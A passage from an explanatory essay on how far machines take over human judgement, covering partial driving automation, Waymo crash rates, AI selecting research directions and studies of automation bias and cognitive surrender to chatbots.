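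At Level 2, the driver's main task is to notice when the software can no longer be trusted. Deciding when to trust a machine is part of judgement as defined earlier, and drivers have often done it badly. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies that IIHS ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. The cars received two software updates over the three years of the study, and the second improved the attention reminders. Volunteers who drove after both updates were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

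The other study followed 14 drivers new to partial automation as they used a Tesla Model 3. The car checked their attention by sensing small turns of the steering wheel. The drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles with the system on, or roughly one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but apparently was not moving it enough.

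Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond to the reminders in time to prevent escalated warnings. Yet around the time of each warning, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first.

On average, drivers responded to a reminder within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. At 75 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time. Drivers could need longer to take over in an emergency, because someone who looks up from a phone must also work out what is happening and what to do.

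In two fatal crashes in 2024, drivers using partial automation never took over. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, describes both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Each involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the other car's driver. In Philadelphia, another was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone when it hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. According to the vehicles' records, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before either impact. In each case, the driver of a car ahead had swerved around the obstruction moments earlier.

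The investigators attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation display, and attributed that distraction to over-reliance on the automation. Over-reliance also contributed to the Philadelphia crash, but so did alcohol and speeding. These two crashes show that the consequences can be severe when drivers stop watching the road, but not how often drivers do so.

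The drivers also had little help working out when to trust the car. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. A camera tracked the driver's eyes and triggered a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. The NTSB wants regulators to require better monitoring and Ford to detect short distractions that add up over time.

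### Are driverless taxis safer than people?

A Level 4 taxi has no driver whose attention can wander. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares Waymo's analysis of those miles with an independent IIHS analysis of about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

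| Analysis | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| IIHS | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. At the crash rate of human drivers, there would have been about 1,023 over the same distance.

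Waymo calculated its human benchmark by dividing the number of police-recorded crashes involving passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates by the miles people drove there. The company left out motorways and gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crashes are generally more common in dense parts of a city. It also increased the number of human injury crashes, because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%, so the correction explains only part of the advantage.

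Waymo has an interest in the answer, but it publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The IIHS researchers started from crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. They removed duplicates and minor incidents, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car driving itself, which gives the rate of 1.28 that TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

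The advantage varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had few miles of driving to analyze. Other companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a human, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. These results cover only Waymo's cars, which may be much safer than a competitor's.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing this group with new cars full of sensors mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be a harder standard, but Waymo notes that the crash rate of attentive drivers is difficult to calculate because there are no ready figures for how many miles they drive.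 The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but a careful driver should expect a smaller benefit from taking one.

Crash rates also cannot determine how safe a driverless taxi must be. Waymo decides that in a separate review before it releases a new version of its software. Officials in some of America's largest cities are still reluctant to allow the taxis because they worry about traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs. Drivers used to weigh safety against speed themselves, for instance when they chose how large a gap to leave, but a company and its regulators now make that judgement in advance for thousands of driverless taxis.

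### What do the remote staff decide?

When a Waymo taxi encounters something unusual, it can send a request for help to a remote worker. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) explains that these workers give advice but do not steer, and that only a US-based team could move a stopped car. An adviser might suggest which lane to take around an obstruction. The companies say their cars would not follow dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office reports that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident gives reason to doubt this.

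How often the cars need help is unknown. In February 2026 the American senator Ed Markey asked seven companies, and all refused to answer. Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on how much help its cars get. That month, it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo 2026). If those workers had spent every minute helping cars, each ride would have received less than two minutes of help on average. The true figure may be far lower, and most rides may need no help.

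This is close to the role Agrawal and colleagues predicted for people, which was to handle situations too rare for anyone to have decided in advance what to do. But 70 workers for 3,000 cars is roughly one for every 43, so the role employs far fewer people than driving did.

### Does the analogy with driving hold?

The comparison between Waymo and human drivers was possible because driving has a clear goal and quick feedback, which many important decisions lack. A passenger enters an address, and everyone can agree on whether the car has reached it. A driver who brakes too late usually finds out within seconds. Someone choosing between two careers is still deciding what she wants to achieve, and if she chooses the wrong one, she may need ten years to realise it.

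Driving also involves an enormous number of repetitions, but serious crashes are so rare that 271 million miles produced only about 3, compared with an expected 58. A company could get as many repetitions for marriage by pooling the experience of millions of couples, but it would have to wait years for the results and would still need a measure of failure. Divorces are as easy to count as injuries, but while almost everyone agrees that an injury is bad, some divorces are a relief to both people, and some marriages that last are miserable.

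The best reply is that most choices are unlike marriage. Of the 10,000 decisions a year that Gooen hopes to automate, a large share must be about things like what to eat and when to leave for work. A household that orders food every week has about 50 chances a year to learn from its mistakes. It discovers them within days, and its members roughly agree on what counts as a bad order. The analogy is good for choices like these, and machines could plausibly take over most of them.

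Although the law makes companies report crashes, IIHS had to discard about a quarter of the reports and could calculate a crash rate for only one company. No comparable system records when an AI assistant recommends a bad dentist, so customers would have to rely on their own experience or on figures from the company selling the assistant.

The other warning is about the stage before full automation. If an assistant gets 95 of every 100 grocery orders right, its user has little to do except catch the other five, much like the BlueCruise driver. The volunteers in the Volvo and Tesla studies let their attention wander within a month, although a mistake could have killed them. People checking a grocery order have even less reason to stay alert. Their inattention does little harm if the result is a wrong delivery, but the same habit would do serious harm with pensions or medicines.

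### Which decisions moved to machines?

Software fully controls driverless taxis, but they operate on a tiny scale. At about four million miles a week, Waymo's taxis account for less than 0.01% of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. In partially automated cars, software steers while the driver remains responsible for the steering, and this arrangement has worked poorly. Software also chooses the route in driverless taxis and, for many drivers, on journeys to unfamiliar places, though a driver can overrule it at any junction.

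People still choose where to go. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Nobody on board chooses the destination for those miles, but the cars drive them to serve trips that people have chosen or are likely to choose.

Choosing a career is much more like choosing a destination than like steering, which is some reason to doubt that progress in driverless cars is a sign that machines will choose people's careers. The comparison is weaker evidence that people would insist on making such choices themselves, because nobody designed these cars to choose destinations, so passengers have never had the chance to let them.

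## Can AI choose which research is worth doing?

Research is a better test than driverless taxis of whether systems that do the work will also come to decide what work should be done. Machines do a growing share of research work, and AI companies already test how well their systems can choose what to research, whereas nobody designed driverless taxis to choose destinations.

Research *direction* here means choosing problems and approaches, and deciding when to stop. *Execution* is carrying out the work. A biologist is directing research when she chooses to study why a drug fails in some patients, decides to compare the patients' genes, and decides to stop after a year without results. Sequencing the genes is execution. Researchers often call skill at direction *research taste*.

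Choosing which research to do takes both forecasting and judgement. A machine that could estimate every project's chance of success would still need a judgement of how much each result would be worth, as with the two job offers.

### Why people call it the last human part

*When AI builds itself*, an essay published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, compares its AI model, Claude, with an employee gaining experience. New employees fix faults that others have described. Later they are given a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior employees decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic found that Claude did very well on clearly specified experiments but still had large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

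One reason is that feedback on such choices is slow. A programmer learns within seconds whether her code runs, but a scientist may wait ten years to learn whether she picked a good problem, and she rarely finds out what the problems she passed over would have led to. AI systems that learn by trial and error need many trials with a clear score.

People also disagree about what the score should be. Mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* argued that solving open problems serves only some of their subject's many goals. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values, according to Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

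Training a machine to choose research is hard because feedback is slow and people disagree about which research is worthwhile. For the same reasons, it is equally hard to show that human experts choose well.

### Judging proposals

The most direct test of choosing research comes from AI safety. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

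Baig and his co-authors kept only the pairs where the researchers felt strongly confident after the discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

Even 60% may be partly luck. For a model that guesses, the standard error over 92 pairs is

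$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

so about 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested fell within that range. They included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The sample is too small to rank the models, but there is no sign in these results that general progress in AI has brought this skill along with it.

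The test may understate what models can do. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seem to have focused too much on how directly each proposal answered it and too little on how good the research would be. Neither the researchers nor Fable 5 chose between proposals the way a careful funder would. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web.

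Models can also be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether they can tell sound research ideas from unsound ones before anyone has done the work. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound, but recognised only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals and accepted 74.4% of the sound ones. On an equal mix of the two, its accuracy would have risen from about 53% to 65%. Some of what looks like a lack of taste is therefore leniency, which is much easier to fix.

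Researchers can use citations instead of experts' opinions to measure how good a project is. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest, and the models did badly. But its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. A paper can gain them quickly because it is useful or because its subject is fashionable.

### From a problem to an approach

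Choosing among other people's proposals is different from coming up with one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers published in those areas in 2026. As a group, the models could cite as widely as the researchers and took up similar tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the particular approaches the researchers went on to use.

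This need not be a fault, since a model might have found a promising approach that everyone else had missed. To check, *IdeaTaste* had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and lagged furthest behind in expected success. Those containing ideas that no human paper shared did worst. The experts may have undervalued some original ideas, because they judged each approach's chance of success without trying it. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that the models' unusual choices are mostly overlooked opportunities.

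A model trained for the task can do better. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), a fairly small model learned to write proposals that resembled later papers. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of its proposals with ones derived from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 pairs and the other proposal in 25, and called 10 a tie. The three judges of each pair rarely all agreed, so the even score may partly reflect how hard it was to tell the proposals apart. Both proposals in a pair addressed the same research question, so someone else had already chosen the problem.

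The best results for AI come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test that measured the results of trying out research ideas. It set eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked the same way with the same coding agent.

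Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time experts and AI models each needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the humans. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

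So AI can already choose experiments better than specialists can when the problem is fixed and the score is clear. But Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, so that models had to work out what would count as progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall could be due to chance, since there were only four problems, and the human experts used for comparison still had the scoring method. Still, researchers normally work without an agreed score, and one would expect a machine trained on clear scores to struggle with that.

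Well-chosen combinations of existing methods were evidently enough to win within 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by how much was new. None contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, though 72% of them combined published methods in new ways.

### Predicting results and deciding when to stop

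A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems pairs of research ideas and asked which had performed better when tested. The ideas came from papers published after the models' training data ended. On ideas about language processing, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 that could look up related papers was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Across all the subjects tested, it was right 77% of the time. Leading models without the special training did no better than guessing.

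Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a harder task, predicting the actual score of each of 1,173 experiments. The models could see the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores. The researchers divided each error by the typical change between consecutive experiments. If scores usually changed by 4 points, a prediction that was off by 2 points would have an error of 0.5.

Predicting that the score would stay the same as last time gave an average error of 0.61. No method could have got below about 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. Progress has been steady but slow, and if it continues at the same rate, they will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Models have evidently become much better at choosing experiments without becoming much better at predicting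 the results, perhaps because they can so easily run the experiments and find out.

Jaffe and Sherburn's evidence suggests that knowing when to stop is a weak point for AI. The strongest humans began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated a run, so it could mistake luck for progress. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas humans usually changed one thing at a time. It rarely abandoned an idea partway through, except when the software failed.

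Making models reason for longer can change how they behave. When the researchers required Opus 5.0 to write a great deal of reasoning before it could sit idle between experiments, it often recorded a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it cancel the run. It also used less computing time on average, although the improvement was within the margin of error. Cancelling a training run is a small decision, however. No test has yet shown whether a model would abandon a line of research at the right time after a laboratory had spent five years on it.

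### What "leading" research means

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the figure as one of several that would let outsiders follow how far AI is building its own successors. Anthropic calculated it by having its own models rate the work described in internal records, including Slack messages.

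The ratings follow a scale by the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels of driving automation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. "Leads" means AL4, where a human gives a high-level prompt and supervises while AI does most of the rest. A system would identify the problem itself only at AL5, and Anthropic says none of the work it measured had reached that level.

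So the 26% mostly measures execution, with some choice of approach. A person still sets the goal. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's research from the inside. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even with full access, METR could interpret much of that evidence in several ways.

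Claude shows some sign of moving towards directing research. Anthropic tested whether it could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects that people had chosen. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Reports differ on whether Claude had to match the human's choice or beat it. If Claude had to beat it, 64% would mean that Claude usually chose better, but if it only had to match, Claude still chose differently about a third of the time.

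### When people supply the problems

By September 2026, language models had solved important open problems in several fields of mathematics, according to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). A model can do this without choosing any of the problems. If a company gave a model 1,000 open problems and it solved 100 of them, it would have produced 100 new results without deciding whether any of them was worth having.

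In such a case, it would also hardly matter which problems were good bets. A mathematician with 40 working years has to choose her problems carefully, because each may take several years. If an attempt costs very little, a company can try all 1,000 and see which ones it solves. Cheap attempts can therefore replace part of a researcher's judgement even if no machine learns to exercise that judgement, much as a cheap enough decision tool can be worth using even when it chooses slightly worse than its owner would. Attention is then the scarce resource, and somebody still has to judge which of the 100 solutions are worth reading.

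Attempts at the hardest problems are still expensive, and the reasons for choosing them can have little to do with mathematics. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports that an OpenAI team took up the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, after rumours on social media that Anthropic had solved it. The team then spent an estimated $15 million to $20 million on computing to solve it, though the prize was $1 million.

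Who chose the approach is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent months developing an unusual method with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and accused OpenAI of copying it. OpenAI denied that it had any access to their work, as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports. If OpenAI's thousands of AI agents found the approach themselves, that would be impressive evidence that AI can choose approaches to very hard problems, but if Buckmaster is right, they carried out one that people had picked.

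### What happens to a field

Advice that is good for one scientist can be bad for a whole field. Suppose two laboratories want to cure the same disease. One approach has a 0.5 chance of working and another has a 0.4 chance, independently of the first. An adviser consulted by each laboratory separately would recommend the first approach to both. If both follow this advice, the chance of a cure is 0.5, assuming that an approach that fails in one laboratory would also fail in the other. If they try different approaches, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

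AI may already be narrowing the range of research that scientists do. For *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But with the adoption of AI, the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6%, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%.

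Successful scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI need not have caused all the extra output. The narrowing is harder to explain that way. AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which gives each scientist a good reason to move towards those subjects. The study covers several decades, and most of the AI in it was specialised software that never proposed a research topic. Systems that do propose topics could make the narrowing worse if everyone consults the same few, or reverse it if developers design them to direct people to different topics. *IdeaTaste* found that groups of AI proposals can draw on the literature as widely as human researchers do, which suggests that such a reversal is possible.

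Mathematicians have a similar worry about their own subject. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics covered by The Next Web, warns that researchers may prioritise questions because machines can handle them rather than because they matter.

In September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint statement calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which they consider the real goal. They did not dispute AI's progress. According to 第一财经's fuller account of their reasoning, famous problems have been important because whoever solved one had usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. When companies compete over how many problems their models have solved, solving problems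 becomes the goal instead of a sign of understanding, and a model can solve them without anyone understanding more.

The medallists also worry that AI could keep people from learning to choose research problems. Supervisors set students problems partly to develop the abilities they will need for research. If a machine solves the problem first, the student may never acquire the taste needed to choose the next one. Harari describes the same loss of skill with maps, though the evidence on sat-nav shows that such losses can be smaller than people expect.

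Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. Mathematicians accept the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, though it runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI's results in the same way. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI proofs are worthless to mathematicians, but it does less to answer the complaint about who sets the targets, because mathematicians who spend their time interpreting a company's results have let the company choose their subject.

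### Could machines learn to choose?

According to the general argument for displacement, AI will take over research taste as well as execution, and there is a good case for this. Scientists acquire their taste from examples, and a model can study far more of them. Millions of papers record what people tried and what others made of it. The specially trained systems that predicted experimental results and wrote competitive proposals did much better than models without such training, which suggests that ordinary models do badly partly because they lack it. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers on the test in their paper.

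However, what the models learn depends on their training examples. A system trained on citations learns what becomes popular. If it is trained on published papers, it learns which projects scientists chose and completed, but its data contain little about those they abandoned or never began. Job A presented the same difficulty, since only people who had taken the job could report on it.

Tests that measure how often an AI agrees with experts cannot settle this question, because they cannot show whether it chooses better than the experts do. Suppose the experts prefer the better proposal in 80 of 100 pairs. A model that always chose the better proposal would agree with them in those 80 pairs and be marked wrong in the other 20, where the experts were mistaken.

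In research, unlike in marriage or a career, people can follow both paths and compare the results. A funder could collect several hundred feasible projects and have an AI system and a panel of experts independently choose the best ones. It would then fund random samples of the projects that only the system chose and those that only the panel chose. Neither the teams doing the work nor the other researchers who judged the results years later would know who had picked each project. Such a trial is becoming affordable because AI agents could carry out much of the work in some fields.

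If the system's projects turned out at least as well as the panel's, in several fields and by several measures of worth, that would be strong evidence that machines can choose among research projects. A harder test would have the system propose the projects too. If the system succeeded only on the measure its developers had trained it to maximise, such as citations, it would have learned to predict that measure, and scientists would still have to decide whether it was the right one. If models trained specifically to judge research still scored near chance on a large enough test like *TASTE*, while they kept getting better at carrying research out, that would suggest that choosing research is a separate skill that does not come from doing it well. Such a test would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

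## How far do people over-rely on automated recommendations?

The argument that AI will displace deliberation assumes that people will defer to systems that choose better than they do. In experiments, however, people also accept bad advice from automated systems and ignore good advice. Even specialists often accept bad advice. It is much harder to tell how often people make these mistakes in ordinary life, because researchers usually design the systems they test to err far more often than real ones do.

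*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an *error of commission*, which is acting on wrong advice, or an *error of omission*, which is missing something because the system did not flag it. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a tumour because software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it. People can also make an error of commission after checking, if they dismiss contrary evidence or look at it without taking it in.

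### Measuring reliance over 100 cases

Someone who follows advice isn't necessarily over-relying on it, because the advice may be right or she may already have held the same view. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can record her answer before and after she sees the advice, and score her answers separately for right and wrong advice.

Suppose a radiologist examines 100 scans and says whether each one shows a tumour. She then sees the software's answer for each scan and gives a final answer. The software is correct on 80 of the scans.

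| Her first answer | Software's answer | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 |

Only the 30 cases where she and the software disagreed reveal how she uses advice:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers she gave up for wrong advice}}{\text{cases where only she was right}} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%$$

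$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers she kept despite right advice}}{\text{cases where only the software was right}} = \frac{6}{20} = 30\%$$

A person using the software over-relies on it 60% of the time, yet it raises her score from 70 to 78. She would have scored 80 by always accepting its answer and 90 by accepting it only when it was right.

Many studies record only the final answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. By that measure, the radiologist in the example shows automation bias in 16 of 20 cases (80%), although she would have made 10 of those mistakes without the software. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who receive advice with people who do not.

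Advice can also change how sure people are without changing their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when trainees changed only their confidence after reassessing a mammogram with AI, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A trainee who was rightly unsure might then feel sure enough not to ask a colleague.

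### From cockpits to mammograms

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether an automated aid causes errors that people would not otherwise make. They compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid.

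The students without the aid did better overall. *Automation*, a report on the same kind of comparison, attributes at least the omission errors to the aid, because people without it faced the same events. But it found that people with the aid did modestly better on events where the aid worked properly. The students were not airline pilots, so the experiment is better evidence that an aid can cause omissions than of how often trained crews make them.

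Similar errors occur in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

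Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

These figures combine over-reliance on wrong suggestions with the help that correct ones gave, and they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides that comparison for a different task, in which nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The sample was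 tiny, but the results suggest that enough expertise can protect people from some false alarms.

Errors of omission may be harder to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On examinations where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% working alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

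Real systems are wrong less often, and their overall effect can be good. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, where screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. People prone to automation bias can therefore still do better with a system than without it, like the radiologist who improved from 70 to 78.

### Cognitive surrender to a chatbot

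A chatbot can give a complete answer to almost any question, and reasons for it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but still directs the reasoning.

They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It gave a short explanation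 either way.

People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those who could consult the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates over-reliance, because many people make the same mistakes without the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles that people answered without consulting the chatbot. If having the chatbot available affected accuracy only when people used it, its wrong advice lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points (14.3 points divided by 0.528, the share of puzzles on which people used it).

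The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it averaged roughly 51%, slightly better than those without it. The difference in confidence was larger, with chatbot users rating theirs at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Their confidence did not clearly fall as the chatbot gave more wrong answers, and people who feel this sure have little reason to check the next one.

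People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. The participants had some reason to trust the chatbot, since nobody had told them it would often be wrong, and an ordinary chatbot would make far fewer mistakes on such puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, but their experiments show that people often fail to notice when the system has become worse, which is when deferring harms them.

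Surrender may also harm people later by reducing what they learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and retained less of what they were meant to learn. It argues that calculators did not have this effect because students still had to do the reasoning.

### Following personal advice

People also ask chatbots about their health, careers and relationships, where questions often lack the clear right answers that puzzles have. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a personal matter and received advice, while a randomly chosen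 control group talked about hobbies or interests.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. In the control group, which had discussed hobbies with the chatbot, 59.5% said the same. When the researchers gave the chatbot personal details, such as the participant's age and answers to questions about the problem, the share who said they followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The chatbots people use every day may have far more information about them, but the trial did not test whether this would increase the share further.

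In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people were about as likely to follow a chatbot's consequential advice as its trivial advice. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed its advice. One would expect people to take more care when more is at stake, and these participants may have done so in ways the trial didn't record, such as talking to a doctor first. The researchers did not vary the stakes at random, so people with serious problems may also have asked for different kinds of advice.

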